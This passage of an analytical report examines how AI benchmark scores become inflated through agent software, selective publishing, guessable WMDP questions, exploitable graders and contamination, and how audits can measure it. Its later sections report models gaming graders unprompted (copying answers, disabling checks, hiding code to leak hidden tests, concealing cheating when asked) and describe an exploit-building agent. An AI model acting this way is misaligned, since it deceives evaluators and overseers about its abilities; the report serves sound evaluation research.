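A developer can also raise a model's score without changing the model, by improving what surrounds it, and the gain can be as large as the one between model generations. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis of such choices. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the agent program, which gives the model its tools and manages its steps, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. By comparison, the best published score on that benchmark had taken six months to rise by six points.

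Whether such a gain carries over to a real attack depends on what the software does. A program that keeps good notes on what the model has tried would help with any long task, and a criminal could install it too, whereas one that tells the model to check the usual hiding places for a flag helps only with CTFs.

Even useful agent software makes it harder to map scores to harm if the software changes between models. An analyst who compares last year's model in a plain agent program with this year's model in a tuned one will credit the model with gains that came from the software. Rerunning the older model in the new program would show how much of the increase is due to each.

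### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

To see how much this could raise a score, the team entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance can easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models. If that margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but their paper reports inconsistent gains,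 about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

When the variants differ, the Arena's visitors may actually prefer the winner, in which case only part of its lead would disappear in a second test.

Luck could matter as much on a small hacking benchmark. A model with an even chance at each of Cybench's 40 tasks would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of eight points, and the best of ten such runs would average about 62%. This is close to the largest effect luck could have, because real models solve some tasks nearly every time and others never. If every developer published the best of ten runs, published scores would exceed the models' average scores by a constant amount, and that gap would widen only if developers began to try many more variants.

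### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens when someone uses a proxy to pursue a goal. For a hacking benchmark, the proxy is the score and the goal is to know the model's hazardous skill.

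The regressional variant needs only an imperfect measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as M = G + noise, where M is the proxy and G the goal. Choosing the highest M tends to select for high noise as well as high G, so G will usually be lower than M suggests. For example, when someone chooses the higher-rated of two identical models on Chatbot Arena, the whole difference in rating is noise. No choice of proxy avoids the effect. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyse more than 4,000 models on another leaderboard and argue that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise.

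In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy reaches values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. On SWE-bench Verified, this happens above about 84%, where further gains come mostly from luck or leaked details that help models pass faulty tests. Someone who learned what the scores mean from models at 50% would misjudge a model at 90%.

Causal failures occur when someone intervenes in the system that links a proxy to its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests with correlated results, which will probably correlate less if a teacher drills general test-taking technique. The Arena experiment fits this pattern, because the extra data directly affected the chat score but did not change the knowledge score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example involving reward models, which are programs that learn to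 predict which answers people prefer. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training a model to score well on it then produces longer answers of the same quality.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. An analyst wants to know how capable a model is, while the company that built it wants a high rank and knows which score the analyst will look at. Choosing one public score from 27 private versions would help the company at the analyst's expense. But developers commonly compare several candidates before a release, so the number of versions alone isn't enough to establish a motive.

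Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* against diagnosing a variant from its symptoms, since a score that stops tracking skill looks much the same whatever the cause. The distinction matters for the remedy because repeated runs reduce the regressional effect but not the causal one.

### Do benchmark scores share one general factor?

Scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together, whereas one would expect them to drift apart if targeted training produced mostly narrow gains. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, correlated at 0.79, and those in different categories at 0.68.

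Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, to the data behind the organisation's index of 39 benchmarks. One such sum accounts for about half of the variation, and all the main benchmarks have positive weights in it. This favours the view that models are really improving. It also allows a rough check on a suspicious score, since a model trained narrowly for one benchmark should do better on it than its other results predict.

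The check fails if developers train for everything at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores look almost the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance, so raising it improves every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

A second, smaller pattern in the data is some evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that do well at operating software from those that do well at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models at the software end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI says the second pattern is only borderline significant.

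Benchmark scores also look more unified than they are when a comparison spans several years. Early models do badly at everything and later ones do well, so their scores will be highly correlated whatever the cause. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) therefore split models into periods and compared their scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation in the year to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024, after models trained to reason at length had appeared. The later figure rests on four models, and unrelated random scores for that few models would typically give about 60%, so the drop may be weak evidence about the models. Krakauer calls the results provisional.

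This question matters for SaferAI's pilot, in which experts inferred from one solved CTF that a model would have other abilities useful to a criminal. That inference is sound in a deep world, even when the developer trained for CTFs, but in a contingent world the model may be able to solve CTFs and have few of the other abilities.

### The study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 widely used text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in how quickly those with public and private test data saturate. If access to the test items drove scores up, one would expect the public benchmarks to saturate sooner.

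The study measures saturation by how well a benchmark separates the five best models. It takes the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, divides it by the error to be expected from a test of that size, and converts the result into an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

An index near 1 means the differences are within the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more).

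The index can't detect score inflation. For example, if the top five models score between 65% and 70% on a 100-question test, the index is 0.94. If training for the format then raises every model's score by 15 points without improving its skill, the index barely changes, to 0.92.

The comparison of public and private tests is also weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial difference. The finding is a reason to doubt that secrecy alone keeps a benchmark useful, but it is not evidence that leaks are harmless or that scores on public tests reflect real ability.

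Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks tended to be more saturated (55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two). They suspect a form of targeted training, repeated optimisation against a fixed format, which can happen even without leaks. The trend was not statistically significant, and they acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Real gains in skill could also explain it, since models have had more time to catch up with older benchmarks.

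### Has anyone trained on a benchmark of hazardous skill?

None of these studies documents a laboratory deliberately training a model on a benchmark of hazardous skill. Singh and colleagues studied chat, and they infer that companies train on Arena data because the companies have incentives to do so and some receive a large share of the data, about a fifth of the total each for Google and OpenAI. OpenAI questioned three leading models and found that they had seen material from a programming benchmark, but this did not show that anyone had chosen the material for training. These findings leave open whether a developer has trained on Cybench or a virology test, and how much practice in CTF-like environments would help a model attack a real network.

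Unlike a high rank on a chat leaderboard, a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can oblige a company to add costly safeguards, which gives it a reason not to aim for one. But companies that defend networks will pay for a model that finds security flaws, and many more customers will pay for one that writes and repairs code. Training models for these customers could raise hacking scores even if no one aims at a hacking benchmark.

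## Guessable answers and exploitable graders

Flaws in a benchmark can also inflate scores. The wording of multiple-choice options may reveal the right answer, and the grading program in an agent test may accept something other than a solution. A model can benefit from either flaw without having seen leaked answers or been trained for the test.

### WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), released in March 2024, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Subject experts wrote questions about harmless facts that lie close to the dangerous ones, so that a high score suggests hazardous knowledge without the test teaching any. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%.

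The biology part has 1,273 questions on topics such as virology, reverse genetics and using viruses to deliver genes. Researchers often use it to check whether a safeguard has removed hazardous knowledge from a model. It tests only facts, whereas some newer virology tests also use images.

### The options without the questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing texts on hazardous biology from a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of the subject. They needed a test that an ignorant model would fail. WMDP was a doubtful choice because always picking the longest option scores 46% on its biology questions.

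They therefore ran a choices-only test, which gives a model the four options but not the question. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 51.38%, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B scored 50.12%. Leaked answers probably don't explain Llama 3.3's score, because its reported knowledge cutoff was three months before WMDP's release.

All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly (31.81% of the total). If each had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions. If they had reached their actual scores independently of one another, all three would have been right on about 180. The overlap suggests that the models responded to the same features of the options.

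O'Brien and colleagues classified these 405 questions as exploitable through shortcuts, meaning cues that give away the answer to a model that lacks the knowledge being tested. They kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. The published figures imply that the three models scored between 27% and 34% on this subset when shown only the answer options, which is close to chance. But some of that drop was inevitable, because the method removes questions that these models got right. It also keeps any question that only two of them could guess, so another model might still find usable cues.

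### Data filtering on shortcut and robust questions

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200. This removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in a short final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let some back in.

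| Training data | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Although the filtered models were trained on little of the relevant literature, they still answered about half of the shortcut questions correctly, twice the chance rate. On the robust questions, they scored nine or ten points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. The full test, on which the weakly filtered model scored 41%, therefore makes the filtered models look more knowledgeable than the robust subset does.

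Yet filtering out biology texts lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on shortcut questions and by only about nine on robust ones. If the shortcut questions required no biology, filtering should have barely changed those scores. Some familiarity with the subject evidently helps a model spot the right option, even when it could be guessed.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models without showing them the list of options. In this format, known as cloze, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its choice. The model processes each answer separately, so it can't compare them or use their relative length as a clue, and the calculation corrects for length. On the 1,076 questions that make sense without visible options, the filtered models scored at about chance.

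### How to read a total score

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, succeeding with probability g. Its total score S is then:

S = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (S − g) / (1 − g)

People usually assume that g is 25% on a test with four options. The choices-only results suggest that for capable models on WMDP-Bio it is closer to 50%, which changes what a given score says about knowledge:

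| Total score | Share known if g = 25% | Share known if g = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 60% | 47% | 20% |
| 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 73% | 60% |
| 90% | 87% | 80% |

A model with no knowledge can thus score 50%, and the score overstates knowledge less as it rises. The formula treats all questions as equally guessable, but it gives the same result if a model can always answer a third of them without knowledge and must guess the rest at random, provided that its knowledge is spread evenly over both kinds. O'Brien and colleagues found something close to this second case.

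Guessable questions alone do not inflate gains. If the chance of guessing correctly, g, stays at 50%, a rise in score from 60% to 80% means the share of answers the model knows has grown by 40 points, more than the 27 points an analyst would infer by assuming g is 25%. But newer models may be better at guessing, which would inflate gains. A model that knows a fifth of the answers would score 40% with blind guesses and 60% if it could use the options to guess correctly half the time. Its score would rise by 20 points without any new knowledge, which would be decoupling.

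Different corrections for guessing give very different estimates of how much the same model knows. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the whole biology test, which means it knew 63% of the answers if it guessed right on 25% of the others, and 45% if it guessed right on 50% of them. Its score on the robust questions, corrected for ordinary chance, implies 53%, and its cloze score implies 28%. The cloze figure may be too low, because a model can know a fact and still assign a higher probability to the wording of a wrong answer.

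The total and robust scores rank the seven small open models that O'Brien and colleagues compared, including their own unfiltered one, in the same order. Each model's total score was eight to ten points above its robust score. The gap looks constant across these models, but that is weak evidence that much larger models with better guessing skills would show the same one.

The hacking questions in WMDP may have a similar weakness, although the evidence is thinner. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) is about erasing hazardous knowledge from a model so that an attacker can't bring it back. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where an attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven. The attack may therefore have partly restored the model's ability to guess. With only 28 questions, though,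 chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about one time in eleven.

### When guessing takes knowledge

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may be using partial knowledge rather than a trick, as students do when they rule out false options or infer the question from the choices.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested whether writing out their reasoning helped 12 models choose the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They used 1,000 questions from each of three general tests, at school, college and graduate level. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test. When the models could also see the question, reasoning helped in 25 or 27 combinations (the paper gives both numbers). GPT-5 reached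 55.7% on the school science test from the options alone.

The researchers then read 180 of the written explanations, half from correct answers and half from wrong ones. Some relied on superficial cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, noticed what several had in common, or tried to reconstruct the question. When models tried to reconstruct the question and answered correctly, their reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time on the school test and 77% on the college test. When they answered wrongly, it matched 9% and 13% of the time. Superficial cues were more common in the explanations for wrong answers.

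Written explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The ones Balepur and colleagues studied passed three standard checks, including one in which the researchers planted an obvious cue and checked whether the explanations mentioned it. They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, although none of the reconstructed questions was an exact copy.

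If the same holds for WMDP, some of the 405 "shortcut" questions do test hazardous knowledge. A model that can infer a virology question from four possible answers must know some virology, which would explain why filtering reduced scores on those questions so much. But this knowledge is weaker than what an attacker needs, because someone trying to grow a virus doesn't have a list of four procedures, one of which is certain to work.

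### How BenchMarker separates the two cases

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic check. It gives three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) only the answer options. Each model reasons step by step, chooses an answer and guesses the question. Another model judges whether that guess means the same as the real question. The tool reports a shortcut only if, by majority vote, the models choose the right answer and fail to infer the question.

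One example has four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that picks the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but one that infers the question is probably about recycling, because the other three don't break down, has answered roughly what the test asked.

Choices-only accuracy can greatly exaggerate the problem of shortcut questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, choices-only accuracy was 83%, but BenchMarker found shortcuts in only 6% of the questions. Across 12 benchmarks, removing the shortcut questions did not change the ranking of ten models, and on average the models did no better on those questions than on the others.

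GPT-5 is an imperfect judge. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 questions, whereas a rule that never reported a shortcut would have agreed on 64%. GPT-5 had also helped select those questions. WMDP was not among the 12 benchmarks, so this work does not show how many of the 405 questions a model could answer with no relevant knowledge. The 46% score from picking the longest option shows that WMDP contains strong cues, but not how much models rely on them.

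Fixing faulty questions is harder than finding them. MMLU-Pro, a revision of the general-knowledge test MMLU, adds wrong options written by AI models to make guessing less effective. BenchMarker flagged implausible wrong options in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct answer in 22%, up from 10%. Models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, but partly because some questions made them choose between two right answers.

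### The Berkeley exploit study

Agent tests have no answer options that could give away the correct answer, but their graders have to inspect whatever the agent leaves behind. A grader exploit lets an agent be marked correct without doing the task. OpenAI found the opposite flaw in SWE-bench Verified, where many tests rejected correct repairs.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on an agent built to exploit the graders of eight prominent agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes how, without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistance), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use).

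In May, the same group extended the work in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles material that the tested agent controls. It then searches for known types of flaw, and finally writes an exploit and refines it to earn as many points as possible. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

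BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks tested, with near-perfect scores on nine, and identified 219 flaws. Wang and colleagues group the flaws into eight types. In some benchmarks, for instance, the agent and the grader share an environment, the agent can reach the answers, or the grader trusts a result that the agent could have altered. Others give the agent more permissions than the task requires, or use a language-model judge that a cleverly worded answer can influence.

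These results show how many points cheating could earn on a benchmark, but not how much it has inflated published scores. The Berkeley agent was built to cheat, whereas an ordinary model is usually trying to do the task and may never look for a flaw. The benchmarks also covered software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and command-line work, not hacking. A CTF grader checks only the flag, so it has less to exploit, although agents sometimes find a flag left exposed.

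Much of the problem can be fixed. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, the team alternated between running BenchJack and fixing what it found. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, it could find no remaining exploits in two of the benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, though a different attacker might still find one. Repairs also change the test, so scores from before and after them are not comparable.

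### Models that cheat without being told to

Ordinary models sometimes cheat. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed SWE-bench score of 81.4%. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories, and without those answers it would have scored about 20 points lower.

Hacking tests have the same problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own test logs with an AI tool and had people confirm the cases of successful cheating. CAISI distinguishes contamination from grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the scoring system without doing what the task intended. Some models looked up walkthroughs of CTF challenges online. Others crashed a server with a generic flood of traffic instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about. On coding tests, some switched off checks or wrote code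 that handled only the test cases.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on CTF tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to get around the rules. According to the institute's report, which CyberScoop quotes, the models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked" and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore can't rely on asking a model how much of its score is genuine.

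Cheating on a hacking test can sometimes be evidence of hacking skill. A model that breaks into the test's own infrastructure to find a flag has failed the intended exercise, but it has still carried out a break-in. Its score overstates its ability to exploit the intended flaw and may understate its ability to find an easier way in, which is what a real attacker would want. A model that reads a flag left in an open file earns the same point but has shown much less skill.

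### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, provides a striking example of how much the treatment of cheating can matter. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. To find it, METR gives the agent software tasks with known or estimated completion times for skilled people, then fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of ten hours means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon isn't how long the agent can run.

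In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends on what the tester does with such runs:

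| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, counting them as successes assumes that it could, and discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on them as on similar tasks. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

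The results differ so much partly because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, which means a modest change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. If the rate falls by ten percentage points with each doubling of task length, and counting cheated runs as successes raises it by ten points, the horizon doubles. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes between four and five doublings.

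Even the lowest figure may be too high, because any run with undetected cheating counts as a success. It would be too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR also notes that the agent's instructions and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different horizon for the same model even with the same scoring rule.

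METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

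Cheating also complicates comparisons over time, because its rate varies with the model, the task and the instructions, and a more capable model may find exploits that an earlier one missed. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 METR saw OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploit graders in more than 30% of runs. If testers count exploits as successes, scores can rise faster than skill. If they count them all as failures, a model that becomes more skilled and also cheats more can appear to have made no progress.

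## Measuring how much of a score gain is real

To measure score inflation, a tester runs an older and a newer model on both the benchmark and an audit set of fresh tasks, and compares the gains:

inflation = (rise in benchmark score) − (rise in audit score)

Suppose the newer model raises the benchmark score from 20% to 80%, but the audit score only from 20% to 44%. The benchmark gain is 60 points and the audit gain is 24, so 40% of the benchmark gain carries over to fresh tasks and the other 36 points are inflation.

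### A method from school testing

The comparison comes from research on American schools, mainly by the education researcher Daniel Koretz. Education Week (2008) reports one of his examples. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's own test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that schools had little reason to drill for. Koretz concluded that the state gains were "bogus".

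Few cases are that clear. CRESST (2003), a research centre for educational testing, warns that comparing trends on two tests is useful only when the trends differ greatly. One reason is that two tests rarely measure exactly the same thing. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) list ten dimensions on which state tests differ from the national one, and any of these could make the trends differ even if scores were not inflated.

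A more sensitive approach, described by CRESST, is to find out which parts of a test improved most and whether teachers had concentrated on them. For a hacking benchmark, the equivalent would be to check whether the gains are largest on the kinds of task that the developer's training environments imitate, but outsiders seldom know what those are. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* describes a research project that planned to put audit questions inside the ordinary exam, so that every sitting would also produce an audit score. Benchmark makers could copy this by adding some fresh tasks to each release and reporting scores on the old and new tasks separately.

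### When the audit set is harder

The formula assumes that the two sets are equally difficult. If the audit tasks are harder, the formula can show inflation where there is none. The table shows three imaginary models whose scores are entirely genuine. Each model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on the audit set are a quarter of its odds on the other set.

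| Model | Benchmark | Harder audit set |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 20% | 6% |
| Middle | 80% | 50% |
| Newest | 94% | 80% |

Between the oldest and middle models, the benchmark score rises by 60 points and the audit score by 44, which looks like 16 points of inflation. Between the middle and newest models, the benchmark score rises by only 14 points because it is close to its maximum, while the audit score rises by 30. The formula now gives minus 16, as if the benchmark understated progress, even though the difference in difficulty between the two tests has not changed.

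A model trained before the benchmark was published can serve as a control because it could not have seen the answers. Any gap between its scores on the two sets reflects a difference in difficulty, not leaked answers. In the opening example, the older model scored 20% on both sets, which suggests that they were equally hard, provided that this model had not seen the answers.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show how much a contamination test depends on having a clean model as a control. They compared models' accuracy on original and reworded questions. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions, because rewording the misleading endings had made the questions harder for every model. Deliberately contaminated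 models showed a similar gap, so an auditor without a clean model would have judged every model contaminated.

Often, however, no available model is old enough to be a clean control. In one dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine of the benchmarks had no model that predated them. A larger set of 69 models included a few clean ones, but they were old and weak, and the estimated effect of exposure changed sign depending on how Xiao and Cheng weighted the questions. For hacking benchmarks built from old CTF challenges, the control has to predate the players' published solutions, not just the benchmark, and a model that old may solve almost nothing. If it solves two of 40 benchmark tasks and one of 40 audit tasks, the tester learns very little about which set is harder.

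Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, propose a substitute for clean models. They split the gap between original and reworded questions into two parts:

observed gap = effect of exposure + effect of the rewriting

Opoku and Banahene estimate the effect of rewording by writing new questions, keeping them private, rewording them in the same way as the public ones, and testing the same model on both versions. The method assumes that rewording affects the private questions about as much as the public ones. They therefore allow for a mismatch, set at two points in their main rule, and show how the conclusion changes as the mismatch grows.

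The audit set must also be large. With 40 tasks in each set, as in Cybench, the 95% interval for inflation in the opening example would run from about 10 to 62 points, assuming the four scores were independent samples. With 200 tasks in each set, it would run from 24 to 48. Writing 200 realistic hacking tasks is expensive, and the set loses its value once the tasks or their solutions become public.

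### The item-response model

Psychologists who design exams have a standard way to compare people who took tests of different difficulty. The item-response model gives the probability that someone answers a particular question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or AI model, and b is the difficulty of the question on the same scale. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. A question with high discrimination separates strong candidates from slightly weaker ones, while one with zero discrimination gives everyone the same chance. The table of three models above follows from this formula, with a = 1 and audit tasks that are 1.39 units harder.

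Exposure weakens discrimination. Suppose that a model recalls the answer with probability z and otherwise has to work it out. Its chance of success becomes:

P = z + (1 − z) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A weak model might answer a question correctly 20% of the time and a strong one 80% of the time. If each also has a 50% chance of recalling the answer, their success rates rise to 60% and 90%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 30, so the question is half as useful for telling which model is better.

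Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use the same factor in an economic model of how benchmarks wear out. They write the discriminating power of a question as:

d = φ(b − c) × (1 − z)

The capability of the best current models is c. The function φ is highest when a question's difficulty matches c and falls as the question gets easier or harder, because a question that all leading models pass or all fail doesn't distinguish between them. Exposure, z, runs from 0 to 1 and covers leaked questions, close variants and training aimed at the format. A fully exposed question has no discriminating power at any difficulty. Esposito and Zhang assume this form rather than estimating it from test results.

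They also expect easy questions to leak more than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones and circulate them less widely. That may not be true of hacking, where players publish solutions to hard challenges too.

Leaked answers make gains look smaller if all models are equally exposed to them, as in the example where 60 points became 30. They inflate gains when newer models are more exposed than older ones. Suppose an older model has seen none of the answers and scores 20%, while a newer model with the same ability has a 50% chance of recalling each answer. The newer model scores 60%, a gain of 40 points without any new skill.

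Exam researchers say a question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. In *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) explored whether DIF could separate real gains from inflation in schools. Xiao and Cheng applied the idea to 47 public AI models by ranking them on the original questions and then on reworded ones. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

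This is reassuring for someone who wants to know which model is best, but less so for a risk analyst. A score-to-harm mapping uses the score itself rather than the model's rank, so it gives the wrong probability of harm even if every model's score is inflated equally. The comparison also covered only open models and general tests such as school mathematics.

The item-response model may not be able to separate ability from exposure using responses alone, because newer AI models tend to have more of both. The basic version also assumes that a single ability explains every answer. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 81 AI models and 398 prompts on HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. In predicting held-back responses, the standard version with one ability had an error of 0.47, and adding a second ability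 cut it to 0.29. A more flexible version with one ability reached 0.32, still clearly worse than the version with two. Refusing requests is not a hazardous skill, but hacking may well involve several abilities too, since an AI model can be good at cryptography and poor at attacking websites.

### What rewording can't reveal

Rewording a benchmark's questions takes much less work than writing new ones. A model with the skill should do equally well on the original and reworded versions, while one that memorised the original should do worse on the reworded version.

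Opoku and Banahene tested this by deliberately contaminating models. They trained four small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, mixed with other material, and held out another 100 questions. They measured how much more the models improved on the leaked questions than on the held-out ones, using both the original wording and paraphrases the models had never seen. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over four training runs.

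| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Gap visible to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About three-quarters of the effect (interval 50% to 113%) carried over to the paraphrases, so an auditor who compared the two wordings would have missed it. The models did not improve in the same way on the questions left out of training, so they had learned the particular problems, as well as their wording, rather than a general skill. For StableLM, the audit result would have been evidence against contamination.

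A similar experiment with ARC, a multiple-choice science test, gave an even starker result. Training on the questions and their correct answers raised StableLM's accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and 51 points on rewritten questions that kept the same answer options. When the rewriting also changed the options, the gain was still 24 points. These experiments used small models and deliberate, concentrated leaks, so the share of inflation that rewording misses may be different in a large commercial model. But a small gap between scores on original and reworded questions doesn't rule out serious inflation. The same caution applies when researchers rewrite a CTF challenge's code without changing the attack.

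Published error rates depend heavily on how strict the auditor is. Xiao and Cheng's check flagged 62% to 86% of the models that researchers had trained on original test questions, and neither of the two models trained only on legitimate material. It flagged none of the eight models trained on paraphrased questions, but comparing the paraphrases with newly generated questions did reveal the contamination in those models.

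Under Opoku and Banahene's main rule, a gap counts as contamination only if it is too large to be explained by chance or by the rewriting. With 200 questions and their original control sets, this rule detected a planted ten-point advantage in 5% of simulated audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. Its false alarm rate was at most 0.4%. A simpler rule that ignored the effect of rewriting detected nearly every ten-point advantage, but it could not distinguish gaps caused by exposure from gaps caused by harder wording.

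New questions of the same type avoid part of the problem. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, a set of new problems that its makers matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on it, while others showed almost no drop. But any audit set that keeps the benchmark's format, including GSM1k, could miss gains that come from training on that format.

### Deleting parts of a question

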